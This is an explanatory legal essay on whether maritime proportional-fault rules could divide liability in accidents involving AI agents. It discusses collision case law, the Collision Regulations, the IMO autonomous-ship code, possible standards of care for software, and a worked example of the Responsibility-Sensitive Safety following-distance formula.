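# Maritime proportional fault as a model for dividing liability in AI agent accidents

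## The parties, the ways to share a loss, and a running example

Under proportional fault, maritime courts divide the cost of a collision when more than one ship is to blame. A court works out which navigation rules each ship followed or broke, assigns each ship a percentage of the fault, and makes it bear that percentage of the combined loss. A 1910 treaty brought the rule into international law, and most maritime states now apply it. The rule may also suit accidents involving an *AI agent*, meaning software that chooses and carries out actions itself, such as a ship's navigation system, a self-driving car or a program that operates a computer. Such an agent often works under written rules, as a ship's officer does, and the other party to the accident may also have broken those rules.

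### The parties and their rules

An AI agent has no money, so a court has to look to the people and firms around it. The *developer* is the firm that built the agent or the model inside it. The *deployer* is the firm or person that puts the agent to work; for a ship, this is the operator. The *human counterpart* is the person on the other side of the accident, such as the skipper of the other vessel or the driver of the other car. Carey (2023), in *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels*, sees no sense in treating a ship's software as the shipowner's legal agent unless the software could compensate the owner for its errors.

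Many autonomous ships also have someone watching from a control centre ashore. *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026) describes an industry that has moved from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones. The AI side of a collision can therefore include a developer, an operator and a supervisor, although collision law has traditionally treated that side as one ship. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adopted a non-mandatory safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026.

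An agent is *rule-following* if it acts within explicit rules set by the law or by its maker. For example, a self-driving car must obey traffic law, and the maker of a program that operates a computer may forbid it to spend money without asking. The research ship *Mayflower*, which crossed the Atlantic without a crew in June 2022, is a maritime example. According to Carey, one component evaluated the Collision Regulations, the international navigation rules of 1972, and produced a map of unsafe situations, which the AI then used to choose how to avoid the danger. A rule-following agent can still break a rule, or follow one when a competent mariner would have departed from it.

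### Negligence

Claims after an accident usually rest on *tort*, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongful harm, and especially on the tort of *negligence*. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law recognises. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that causation requires both that the harm would not have happened but for the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could have foreseen the harm.

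*Fault* means a failure to meet the required standard of conduct, and it does not by itself create liability. A driver who looks at a phone instead of the road breaches that standard. If the car hits a pedestrian whom an attentive driver would have avoided, the breach caused the damage. If the pedestrian stepped out too late for anyone to brake, the driver was just as careless but owes nothing. Similarly, Carey writes that a ship's master who ignores the Collision Regulations acts wrongfully but is not liable if no harm results.

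An employer is ordinarily liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, so the operator is liable for a supervisor's lapse. The developer, by contrast, supplies a product. In American law, a person injured by a defective product can often sue the seller under *strict liability*, which does not require proof of fault.

### Ways to share a loss

A court can leave a loss where it fell, put all of it on one party, split it equally, or split it by degree of fault. English admiralty law had most of this worked out by 1815. In that year Sir William Scott, later Lord Stowell, decided the case of the *Woodrop-Sims*, a sizeable American ship that was inbound to London when she sank the much smaller *Industry* in the English Channel, as a *Book Review* of Healy and Sweeney's *The Law of Marine Collision* recounts. Scott listed four possibilities:

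- A storm or some other irresistible force causes the collision and nobody is to blame. Each owner bears whatever loss happened to land on its own ship.
- Both ships are to blame. The owners share the loss.
- The ship that suffered the damage is alone to blame. Its owner recovers nothing.
- The other ship is alone to blame. Its owner pays in full.

The 1910 Collision Convention keeps three of these answers almost unchanged. Its English text appears in the UK Treaty Series' *International Conventions for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1913). Under Article 3, a sole wrongdoer bears the loss. Under Article 2, each side bears its own loss if the collision was accidental or if its cause remains in doubt. The rule on doubtful causes could leave a victim who cannot reconstruct what an AI agent did to bear their own loss, even though no one has found the agent blameless.

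The long argument was over mutual fault, where Scott's rule in practice meant dividing the loss equally. Equal division was far older than Scott. The Laws of Oléron, a sea code of about 1150, required it when a ship under sail struck one at anchor, provided that the master and crew of the moving ship swore they had not done it on purpose. Carey quotes the reason handed down with the text, which was that an owner might otherwise put an old, decayed vessel in the way of a better one, but would be deterred by knowing that the damage "must be divided". The rule had little to do with negligence. Medieval lawyers seem to have treated a collision as a shared misfortune, whose cost could be divided without deciding who was more to blame. English judges later applied the same equal division to cases where both ships were at fault.

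In *Hay v. Le Neve*, a Scottish court divided the damages by degree of blame, finding one ship two-thirds at fault. The House of Lords overruled it in 1824 and ordered the damages split equally. The US Supreme Court adopted the English rule of equal division in 1855.

Article 4 of the 1910 Convention replaced it. If two or more vessels are at fault, each is liable in proportion to the degree of its fault. Liability is still divided equally if the faults appear equal or a court cannot establish their degrees. Britain enacted the change in section 1 of the *Maritime Conventions Act 1911*, and section 187 of the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995* keeps it in nearly the same words. Rares, in *The Collision Convention 1910*, calls the treaty's main rules "almost universally accepted". For some fifty years, English lawyers thought "degree of fault" meant how far each ship's fault had caused the collision.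 It became clear only in the mid-1960s that blameworthiness counts as well, according to Teare in *Apportionment of Liability for Damage Caused by Two or More Vessels*.

### Why the US Supreme Court gave up equal halves

The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, and American courts went on splitting losses equally until 1975. The case that ended the practice began on a windy December night in 1968, when the coastal tanker *Mary A. Whalen* was carrying fuel oil past the mouth of Rockaway Inlet, outside New York Harbor. The Coast Guard's light on the breakwater was out. The captain tried to overtake a tug and its barge, gave up, turned 180 degrees to pass behind them, and set a new course. He believed he was south of the breakwater and heading for open sea, but he was north of it, and the tanker ran onto a sand bar. The trial judge found that he had relied only on guesswork,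 although he had a lookout, a chart, a searchlight, a radiotelephone and radar.

In *United States v. Reliable Transfer Co., Inc* (1975), the trial judge found the tanker 75% at fault and the Coast Guard 25%. The old rule still required him to split the damages equally, so the government paid $50 of every $100 of damage instead of $25. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously abolished that rule. Courts now divide liability for property damage in a collision or stranding in proportion to each party's fault, and divide it equally only when the parties are equally at fault or when nobody can fairly measure their fault.

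The Court reasoned mainly from fairness. It held that splitting the loss equally gives a tolerable result when the two faults are about the same size, and a plainly unfair one otherwise. A slightly careless ship with little damage might owe a large sum to a grossly negligent ship with heavy damage. An older American doctrine made this worse. It required a ship that had broken a statutory rule to prove that the breach could not have contributed to the collision, so a technical breach could cost the ship's owner half the total loss. In the harshest cases, judges had avoided an equal split by declaring the worse offender solely at fault, but the Court considered this another injustice because it let the other ship off entirely.

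The Court also addressed two practical arguments for equal division. The first was that equal halves are easier to apply because degrees of fault are hard to measure. The justices replied that difficulty in some cases does not justify a crude rule in all of them, and that other maritime nations had managed to divide damages by fault. The second was that two owners who both know they were partly to blame can agree on a half each without a trial. The justices observed that a slightly negligent owner had a strong incentive to litigate under the old rule, in the hope of escaping liability altogether. They also cited maritime injury claims, where American courts already compared fault and only 9.6% of the cases that ended in fiscal 1974 reached trial. This shows that people do settle when fault is a matter of degree, but not that they settle as often as under equal division, because the Court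 gave no matching figure for collision cases.

The 1855 Court had hoped that equal division would encourage care on both sides. The 1975 Court thought proportional shares would do this better, because the heaviest penalty would fall on the conduct most likely to do harm. It offered no data, and for AI agents the claim depends on whether the party that can change the software ends up paying the share. The Court's final argument was that the United States was nearly alone among major maritime nations in not using the proportional rule, so a litigant could gain by choosing the country in which to sue.

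The Coast Guard received its own percentage of fault for a broken light even though it had no ship involved, which matters more for AI than it did for shipping. The American holding covers "parties", while the British statute covers the fault of "two or more ships" and the people responsible for them. It therefore seems easier for an American admiralty court than for a British one to assign a software developer its own share.

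### Victims at fault, and wrongdoers who cannot pay

Most of the law on land has also moved toward dividing losses by fault, but it started from a different rule. Under the traditional common-law rule, an *all-or-nothing bar*, a victim whose own negligence contributed to the injury recovered nothing. MWL Law's *Contributory Negligence Comparative Fault Laws Chart* (2018) lists North Carolina and Virginia among the states that keep it. A driver there who is 5% to blame for a crash with a self-driving car gets no compensation. Elsewhere the usual rule is *comparative negligence*, under which the victim's share of the fault reduces the award. Five American jurisdictions applied it to most negligence cases in 1950, and forty-six did by 1995.

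Comparative negligence has more than one version, and Justia's *Comparative & Contributory Negligence Laws* sets out which one each state uses. Arizona has the pure form, in which a victim who is 90% at fault still recovers 10% of the loss. Arkansas has a modified form, in which a victim who is 50% or more at fault recovers nothing. The same percentages can therefore lead to very different payments, depending on where the accident happens. Maritime proportional fault works like the Arizona rule.

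Another choice arises when two or more wrongdoers have harmed a third person. Under *several liability*, each owes the victim only its own percentage. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim may collect the whole recoverable sum from any one of them, however small its share of the fault, and the one who paid may then claim the excess from the others. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* notes that American states differ widely on this. The choice matters when one wrongdoer cannot pay. Suppose a truck hits a pedestrian at night, and a jury holds the driver 85% responsible and the city, which neglected the street lighting, 15%. If the driver has no assets or insurance, the pedestrian collects only 15% of the award under several liability, but can collect all of it from the city under joint and several liability, leaving the city unable to recover the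 driver's share.

The Convention uses both. For damage to ships, cargo and other property on board, Article 4 makes liability several, even towards third parties. For death and personal injury, it makes the ships at fault jointly and severally liable, and a ship that pays more than its share has a right of contribution from the others. British law has the same arrangement, now in section 188 of the 1995 Act, *Loss of life or personal injuries*. The United States never accepted several liability for property damage. Cargo owners wanted to keep their right to recover in full from the ship that was not carrying their goods, and the Supreme Court cited their opposition and a poor translation as reasons the Senate had twice failed to ratify the Convention.

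### The running example

Crewed and uncrewed vessels already collide. On August 10, 2024, a recreational boat on Lake Erie hit a 16-foot uncrewed research vessel that was collecting water samples for a US government agency. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) puts the losses at $186,000 for the drone and $100,000 for the boat. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that American investigators found that the drone was hard to detect and that nobody was monitoring it properly. In September 2025, a 22-metre crew transfer vessel hit a survey drone in a wind farm off the English coast, and the drone sank.

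Findings of this kind do not include percentages of fault. The British investigators' report on the wind farm collision, MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), carries a notice that its purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to determine liability. The report is also inadmissible in court proceedings about liability unless the Chief Inspector or a court decides otherwise. The running example is therefore an invented collision whose numbers stay fixed, so that the reader can follow the whole procedure on one set of facts.

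An autonomous freighter and a fishing vessel are on crossing courses in open water, in daylight and good visibility. The fishing vessel is heading home with its gear stowed, so it has none of the privileges of a vessel engaged in fishing. It also has the freighter on its starboard side, so it is the *give-way vessel* and must keep clear. The freighter is the *stand-on vessel* and must at first hold its course and speed, which its navigation software does. The skipper of the fishing vessel fails to give way. The software alerts the control centre ashore, but the remote supervisor misses the alert. The software then turns the freighter late, and the two vessels collide.

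The operator owns the freighter and employs the supervisor. A separate firm, the developer, built the navigation software. The skipper owns the fishing vessel. Nobody is hurt. The fishing vessel's loss is $5 million and the freighter's is $1 million.

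## Finding which navigation rules applied and whether obeying them was enough

A judge in a collision case first classifies the encounter, because ships have different duties under the Collision Regulations depending on whether one is overtaking the other, the two are meeting head-on, or their courses cross. The judge then lists what each ship had to do and when, and compares that with what the ship did. In *Monford Management Limited (The Owners of the KIVELI) v Afina Navigation Limited*, the English judge, Bryan (2025), did this in great detail after the bulk carriers *Kiveli* and *Afina I* collided off Greece. A nautical assessor, a senior mariner who advises the court on what a competent officer would have done, helped him, but the judge alone decides what the rules mean.

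### Duties in every encounter

Three rules apply in any visibility and any type of encounter. Rule 5 requires every ship to keep a proper look-out by sight, by hearing and by all other available means, including radar. The officer must also use this information to judge whether the ship might collide with another.

Rule 7 governs how an officer judges whether a risk of collision exists. An officer who has any doubt must assume that there is a risk, and must not rely on scanty information. A risk exists if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change, because a ship that stays in the same direction as it gets closer is heading for the same point as the officer's own ship. A risk can still exist when the bearing changes, especially at close range or when the other ship is very large.

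Rule 8 covers action to avoid a collision. As far as circumstances allow, the action must be positive, made in ample time and consistent with good seamanship. A change of course should be large enough for the other ship's crew to notice at once, and officers should avoid a string of small changes. The ships must pass at a safe distance, and a ship must slow down or stop if necessary. The rule contains no figure for "ample time" or "safe distance", so a court has to decide both on the facts.

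### Overtaking, head-on and crossing

The next group of rules assigns roles, and it applies only when the ships can see each other.

| Encounter | When it exists | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking (Rule 13) | One ship comes up on another from well behind, more than 22.5 degrees aft of a line straight out from the other's side | The overtaking ship keeps clear until it is finally past |
| Head-on (Rule 14) | Two power-driven ships meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses, with a risk of collision | Both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side (left to left) |
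| Crossing (Rule 15) | The courses of two power-driven ships cross, with a risk of collision, and neither of the other two rules applies | The ship that has the other on its starboard side keeps out of the way |

An officer who is unsure whether the ship is overtaking another must assume that it is. The same applies when the officer is unsure whether two ships are meeting head-on. In a crossing encounter, the give-way vessel must avoid passing ahead of the other ship if it can. Rule 16 also requires the give-way vessel to take "early and substantial action" to keep well clear.

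The stand-on vessel's duties under Rule 17 change as the ships get closer:

1. It must hold its course and speed, so that the give-way vessel can predict where it will be.
2. It may act as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking proper action. If circumstances allow, it must not turn to port for a ship on its own port side, because the other ship may be about to turn to starboard.
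3. It must act once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. It must then do whatever will best help to avoid it.

The give-way vessel's duty to keep clear continues throughout. Under Rule 34, either ship must sound at least five short, rapid blasts on its whistle if it doubts that the other is doing enough.

In the second stage, the rule permits a stand-on vessel to act, but Bryan notes that good seamanship can require it to. The law firm Hill Dickinson's *Collisions* (2026) cites a 1996 decision, *The Koscierzyna*, in which the court held that a ship being overtaken may have to act before the third stage begins. A stand-on vessel that waits until the third stage, when it must act, may therefore already be at fault.

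Even judges can find it hard to decide which navigation rules applied. In *The Alexandra 1 and Ever Smart*, two English courts held that the crossing rules did not apply, but the Supreme Court held that they did (Jackson 2022, *The Application of the Collision Regulations*).

### Why following the rules is not a complete defence

Under Rule 2(a), nothing in the Regulations excuses a ship, or its owner, master or crew, from the consequences of breaking them or of neglecting a precaution required by *good seamanship* or the particular situation. Good seamanship covers the precautions that competent mariners ordinarily take, whether or not a specific rule names them. An officer could keep the prescribed course, give every prescribed signal and still be at fault for omitting a precaution that any competent officer would have taken. In an older case about the liner *Queen Mary*, Lord MacDermott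 read the rule as a warning that compliance "does not terminate the ever present duty of using reasonable skill and care".

Part (a) adds to the specific rules but does not let an officer replace them with a personal idea of good seamanship. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that complying with the rules is itself a first principle of good seamanship.

Part (b) allows departures from the rules. Mariners must consider all dangers and special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels, that may make a departure "necessary to avoid immediate danger". Courts apply this strictly. A ship that departed from a rule needs clear proof that obeying it would have caused immediate danger, and what it did instead must have been good seamanship. The *Kiveli*'s chief officer told the court that he would not follow the Regulations if he felt it appropriate, which is far more freedom than part (b)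 gives.

The same provision can also count against a ship that obeys the rules. Mariners must have regard to danger while complying, so an officer may be at fault for holding a prescribed course into a danger that only a departure could avoid. Rule 8 has a similar effect because it requires any avoiding action to be taken in ample time and with good seamanship. Making the manoeuvre prescribed for that type of encounter is therefore not a complete answer to a claim unless the ship also satisfied these other duties.

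### The *Kiveli* and *Afina I*

The two bulk carriers collided at 06:01 on 13 March 2021, in open water off the south coast of Greece. It was dark, but visibility was good and the sea was slight. The *Kiveli*, 194 metres long, was heading roughly east with a cargo of phosphate, and the 139-metre *Afina I* was heading roughly west with iron. The *Kiveli*'s chief officer was alone on the bridge because the master had given the other watchkeepers the night off. The parties agreed on an animated reconstruction made from the ships' recorder data, so they disputed few of the movements.

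| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:39 | The ships are 8.7 nautical miles apart, on headings 7 degrees away from exactly opposite. The *Afina I* is 2.1 degrees off the *Kiveli*'s port bow, and the *Kiveli* is 4.9 degrees off the *Afina I*'s starboard bow. They are on track to pass about 400 metres apart. |
| 05:46 to 05:53 | The *Kiveli* turns 3 degrees to port in two small steps. |
| 05:54 | The *Afina I* flashes a signal lamp at the *Kiveli*, whose chief officer does not see it. |
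| 05:55:45 | The *Afina I* begins a gradual turn to starboard, with the ships about 2 miles apart. |
| 05:59:35 | The *Afina I* calls the *Kiveli* by radio. |
| 05:59:40 | The *Kiveli* begins a hard turn to port. Its chief officer announces the turn, and the *Afina I*'s chief officer replies "no port side". |
| 06:01 | The *Kiveli*'s bow hits the *Afina I*'s port side at about a right angle and sticks in a cargo hold. |

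Nobody was hurt. The ships stayed locked together for 20 days.

The *Kiveli*'s owners argued that this was a crossing encounter. The *Afina I* had the *Kiveli* on its starboard side, so on this view it was the give-way vessel and wholly to blame. They also pointed out that the ships would have passed about 480 metres apart if the *Afina I* had not turned. The *Afina I*'s owners replied that the encounter was head-on, so both ships had to turn to starboard, and the *Kiveli* had turned to port.

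Bryan found that the encounter was head-on from 05:39, because the ships were on nearly opposite courses and each could have seen the other ahead or nearly ahead. The bearing between them had varied by only about two degrees since 05:01. On the assessor's advice, he also found that a competent mariner would not have considered a quarter of a mile a safe passing distance. A risk of collision had therefore existed for more than 16 minutes when the *Afina I* turned, which defeated the argument that her turn had created the danger. Both ships should have turned to starboard as soon as it was safe.

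The *Kiveli*'s chief officer was at fault for keeping a poor look-out and for edging to port instead of turning to starboard. His final turn to port was the immediate cause of the collision. The ships would have missed each other by about 66 metres if he had held his course, and by about 185 metres if he had turned to starboard at 06:00. The ship's owners called the final turn an understandable reaction in the agony of the moment, but Bryan considered it the culmination of failures that had begun at 05:39.

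The finding against the *Afina I* was much narrower. The ship was right to turn to starboard under Rule 14, but it turned too late to satisfy Rule 8. The turn was not in ample time, it brought the ships into close quarters, and it would not have let them pass at a safe distance. The assessor thought it would have been better to turn before the *Afina I* first crossed the line of the *Kiveli*'s bow at 05:47:30, about eight minutes before it turned. He also called the turn "slightly stilted", though this mattered less because the *Kiveli*'s chief officer did see it. Bryan's minor criticisms were that the *Afina I* could have tried earlier to find out what the *Kiveli* intended and that it gave no sound signals. He found nothing wrong with its look-out.

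He judged the *Kiveli* four times as much at fault as the *Afina I*, and so divided liability 80:20. The *Afina I*'s 20% was therefore almost entirely for taking the right action too late.

The Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal by the *Kiveli*'s owners on 11 March 2026. The leading judgment, by Foxton (2026), in *Monford Management Ltd v Afina Navigation Limited*, rejected two attempts to narrow Rule 14. The first would have limited "nearly ahead" to three degrees either side of the bow, a figure the owners derived from the technical specifications for ships' sidelights. Foxton held that the words were too loose to have such an exact meaning. On the second, Foxton held that at night it is enough for an officer to see the other ship's masthead lights in line or nearly in line, even if only one of its sidelights is visible.

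The owners also argued that the encounter had become a crossing situation about seven minutes before the collision, as the angle between the ships widened. Foxton held that once the head-on rule applies, it continues to apply until the risk of collision has passed. Otherwise the ships' duties could change partway through a manoeuvre that the rule requires.

The 80:20 division stood. The owners had no permission to challenge it separately, and Bryan had said he would have divided liability the same way in a crossing encounter. It is unclear whether the case will go further. *crossing vs head collision situation explored*, by the South African law firm Deneys, reports that a court granted leave to appeal on 13 April 2026. But it also describes the Court of Appeal hearing as still to come, so it is poor evidence of an appeal to the Supreme Court.

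### Why the *FMG Sydney* bore nothing

The *FMG Sydney* and the *MSC Apollo* collided on 20 August 2020 in the approaches to Tianjin, China. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Admiralty Judgment summaries*, the English court held the *Apollo* solely to blame. It was the give-way vessel in a crossing encounter and had failed to keep clear as Rules 15 and 16 required. The *Sydney* was the stand-on vessel, and the court found that it had not breached Rule 17.

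The type of encounter explains part of the difference between the *Sydney*'s zero and the *Afina I*'s 20%. In a head-on encounter, both ships must act from the start, so either can be late. A stand-on vessel must at first hold its course, so the time it spends doing that cannot count against it. If the *Afina I* had been a stand-on vessel, a court would have measured its delay from a later point.

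But stand-on status alone did not protect the *Sydney*. Bryan concluded that even if the *Kiveli* had been the stand-on vessel, as its owners claimed, it should have turned to starboard about 14 minutes before the collision, when Rule 17 permitted but did not yet require it to act. It would still have borne 80% of the liability. Cooper, the barrister for the *Afina I*'s owners, concludes in *Avoiding a Head-On Collision* that a stand-on vessel may be substantially to blame if its own serious breach was the effective cause of the collision. This part of Bryan's reasoning was hypothetical, and an article on the legal database i-law suggests that the court did not fully consider what each ship could have done in a crossing encounter. The *Kiveli* would also have broken Rule 17 outright by turning to port, so the case is weak evidence of how much liability a stand-on vessel should bear for delay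 alone.

The outcome of both cases depended on whether the ship had breached any duty that applied to it at the time. The *Sydney* had breached none. The *Afina I* chose the right manoeuvre but breached the duty to make it in ample time.

### Classifying an encounter with an AI agent

This step suits accidents in which both sides must follow the same public rules and those rules assign roles. Ships have the Collision Regulations, and self-driving cars share traffic law with human drivers. The step is much less suited to AI agents that operate computers. Suppose an agent's maker forbids it to spend money without asking, and it orders far too many goods from a seller who notices the mistake and says nothing. The maker's rule binds only the agent. The seller never agreed to it and may not know it exists, and no equivalent of Rule 15 settles whether the agent or the seller had to prevent the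 mistake. A court could still find the seller at fault, but it would have to look for the seller's duties in contract or negligence law.

Even at sea, a developer has to turn the words of the rules into numbers. The *Kiveli*'s owners asked the Court of Appeal to set a precise limit for "nearly ahead", but it refused. The assessor had worked with about five degrees either side of the bow. A leading American handbook, *Farwell's Rules of the Nautical Road*, favours five to six degrees, but Foxton notes that it also records American cases that accept 11.25 degrees. Whichever figure the developer picks, a court may later decide that the software misclassified an encounter near the boundary. The provisions on doubt help, since software can treat a borderline case as head-on, as an unsure officer must.

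Under the ruling that a head-on encounter stays head-on, software has to record how the encounter began. If it reclassified the encounter with every radar sweep, its classification could change as the angles widened, and it could apply the wrong rule in the last few minutes.

Hill Dickinson asks whether it is fair to judge mariners by the standards of courts, barristers and assessors when nobody teaches mariners the case law. The objection has less force for a developer, which can hire lawyers to read the judgments and update the software on every ship that uses it. It still has some force because courts in different countries may read the same rule differently. Even within England, Bryan disagreed with the judge in the *Apollo* case about whether both ships must see the lights that Rule 14 describes, and the Court of Appeal left that question open.

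The running example is easier to classify. The courses cross and neither Rule 13 nor Rule 14 applies, so Rule 15 does. The skipper clearly breached Rules 15 and 16 by failing to give way.

The freighter's software was right to hold its course and speed at first. By the time it alerted the control centre, it had presumably detected that the fishing vessel was not keeping clear, so the freighter was free to act. Alerting the supervisor neither warned the skipper nor moved the ship, and the freighter turned late. The freighter therefore resembles the *Afina I* more than the *Sydney*, because it made an avoiding manoeuvre, but not in ample time. The missed alert also counts against the freighter's side, because Rule 2 covers neglect by a ship's owner as well as its master and crew, and the owner employs the supervisor. Rule 2 does not mention the firm that built the navigation software, so at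 this stage the court's list of duties includes none for the developer.

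## Choosing the standard of conduct for an AI agent

Before a court can find that the freighter in the running example turned late, it must decide when the freighter should have turned. For a crewed ship, it asks what a competent mariner would have done. Courts have not settled whether to apply the same standard to software, and the choice may determine whether the AI side was at fault.

### Four possible standards

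The most familiar standard is a competent human in the same position. The skipper would have to prove that a competent officer, with the freighter's radar and its view of the sea, would have turned earlier. A nautical assessor can advise on this without examining any software. The standard tends to favour the human counterpart, because the operator cannot excuse an overlooked boat by showing that software has trouble detecting such boats. It works less well where software can do more than a person. A program that could track fifty ships at once would meet a human standard even if it used only a fraction of that ability. Rule 5 partly solves this problem at sea, since it requires a ship to keep a look-out by all available means, including any infrared camera on board.

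A court could instead compare the software with a reasonable system of the same kind. The skipper would need evidence of how comparable systems behave, perhaps from a simulation of the same encounter. This standard favours developers while the technology is new, because there are few systems to compare, rival firms may refuse to share theirs, and a flaw common to all of them, such as turning late, would look reasonable. Once good systems are common, the standard favours victims, because software could fall short of it even if it outperformed a human officer.

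A court could instead ask whether the outcome was what society may expect. The skipper would need a record of the freighter's speed, course and turns, but not of how the software chose them, so this standard favours claimants. But nobody has written down what society expects, and people may form their expectations from advertising or the last accident in the news. A judge who already knows that the ships collided may also find it hard to call the outcome acceptable.

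Under product law, liability depends on whether the product was defective. In many American states, a claimant who challenges a design must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Under European law, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. A new EU directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. The skipper's experts might try to show that the developer should have set the software to turn a minute sooner. They would need access to the software and a lot of money, which favours the developer.

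The defect test also leaves out the supervisor, who is not a product. It applies to a design's performance across all the encounters a ship will meet, whereas a collision court judges one manoeuvre. A system designed to turn earlier might have saved the fishing vessel but caused more collisions elsewhere, so the design could be sound even though this turn was late.

Suppose a competent officer would have turned three minutes earlier, but the best comparable systems turn when the freighter did. The freighter's turn is a fault by the human standard but not by that of a reasonable system, which would leave the missed alert as the main complaint against the AI side. Proportional fault adds a difficulty because it compares the two sides. If a court measures the freighter against excellent software and the skipper against an ordinary mariner, the freighter's share grows even when both made the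 same mistake.

### Fault on a ship without a crew

The Comité Maritime International (CMI) is an association of maritime lawyers whose drafts led to the 1910 Collision Convention. In January and March 2025, a group of its members met to consider how the Convention would apply to autonomous ships. They discussed the nature of fault more than any other question.

The participants did not think the concept of fault would change. They suggested asking whether the ship's speed, course and turns were what the maritime industry and society are entitled to expect, and noted that this is close to the European test for a defective product. The Convention refers to the fault of the vessel, not of a person, so it already covers autonomous ships if a defective product can count as being at fault.

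Most of the group thought that the standard for autonomous ships should not be much higher than for traditional ships. A court would ask what a "reasonable" autonomous ship would do. A crewed ship does not have to be perfect, and some manoeuvres that end in a collision involve no fault. The participants also doubted that the Convention could contain two different standards of care. If that is right, a reasonable autonomous ship must act much as a competent mariner would, and the remaining arguments will be about details such as what its sensors should have detected.

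They also described fault as an alternative course of action that the ship could and should have taken. The word "should" matters for software because engineers can rerun a collision in a simulator thousands of times and will often find some manoeuvre that would have avoided it. If a court decides that the ship should have made any such manoeuvre, the owner will pay for almost every collision. Some participants worried that a standard this high would amount to strict liability. The treaty would then no longer be based on fault, even though no country had voted to amend it.

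Others suggested that an owner who takes the risk of operating an autonomous ship should perhaps carry a heavier burden, because a party is in principle responsible for the technology it uses, even technology it does not understand or control. Opponents replied that this would punish owners for investing in modern technology, which some may adopt only because crews are hard to recruit.

Whatever the standard, Article 6 of the Convention rules out legal presumptions of fault. The group concluded that a country bound by the Convention could not presume that the autonomous ship was at fault in every collision. A judge could still infer fault from the facts of a case, for example if the ship did something very strange.

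### The IMO's safety code and the master

The participants hoped that the safety code of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) would help define a reasonable autonomous ship. The voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The present code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). Small survey drones like the one on Lake Erie are far below that threshold, although the IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller ships where practicable.

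The full text of the code for autonomous ships is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code's benchmark is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". An autonomous ship has no privileges over other ships and should comply with the Collision Regulations. Its decisions to change course or speed should be "timely", but the code gives no figure for this. IMarEST's *MASS Code*, an article from a marine engineering institute, explains that the code sets outcomes and lets the industry decide how to reach them. A judge who uses the code to decide how early a reasonable autonomous ship would turn will mostly have to rely on what a competent mariner would do.

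The code is much more definite about who is in charge. Every autonomous ship should have a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and in every mode, and who should have the means to intervene. The master may work from a control centre ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

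This stops an operator from arguing that nobody was in command, but it does not make the master responsible for every failure. Under the code, the software should also give remote staff ample time and enough information to take control. The supervisor in the running example may therefore have missed the alert through inattention, or because it came too late or was too easy to overlook. Firms that develop, deploy or operate the software should also be accountable for it under the code. This gives a court some basis for examining the developer's conduct, which the Collision Regulations do not mention.

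It also helps with a case that troubled the CMI group, in which a satellite link fails and the owner asks why that should be the ship's fault. An autonomous ship should have a predefined safe state to enter when it can no longer operate within its limits, including when it loses its connection. The owner or the developer could well be at fault for the lack of a workable fallback, even though the failed link itself may be nobody's fault.

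### Turning careful driving into a formula

Engineers have tried to write careful conduct directly into software. One of the best-known attempts is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model for self-driving cars from the technology firm Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present it as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law. It rests on five common-sense rules:

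- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

The first rule leads to a minimum following distance. The model assumes that the front car suddenly brakes hard. The driver behind takes a moment to respond and, in the worst case, is speeding up during that moment. The rear car then brakes, but less sharply. The minimum distance is what the rear car covers before it stops, minus what the front car covers:

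d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

Here v₁ is the rear car's speed and v₂ is the front car's. The rear car's response time is t, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The minimum rate at which it must then brake is b, and B is the hardest braking by the front car that it must leave room for. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), and the response time is 0.5 seconds. In metres per second squared, a is 2, b is 5 and B is 8.

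| Part of the formula | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel at its original speed before braking | 20 × 0.5 | 10.00 |
| Extra travel from speeding up | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 |
| Rear car's braking distance, from 21 metres per second | 21² ÷ (2 × 5) | 44.10 |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 20² ÷ (2 × 8) | −25.00 |
| Minimum following distance | | 29.35 |

With a response time of one second, the minimum would be 44.4 metres.

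The rule for blame is based on this distance. Once the gap falls below the minimum, the rear driver must start braking within the response time, at a rate of at least b, and continue until the gap is safe. The front driver must not brake harder than B. A driver, human or software, who breaks these limits is responsible for any resulting collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that two cars will not collide if both obey the limits.

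Priority is not a complete defence in this model. A car that has a green light and room to stop must still brake for one stuck in the junction. A driver who sees someone else breaking the rules must brake or swerve if this would prevent a collision without causing another. These duties resemble those of the stand-on vessel, which must eventually act even though the other ship should have kept clear.

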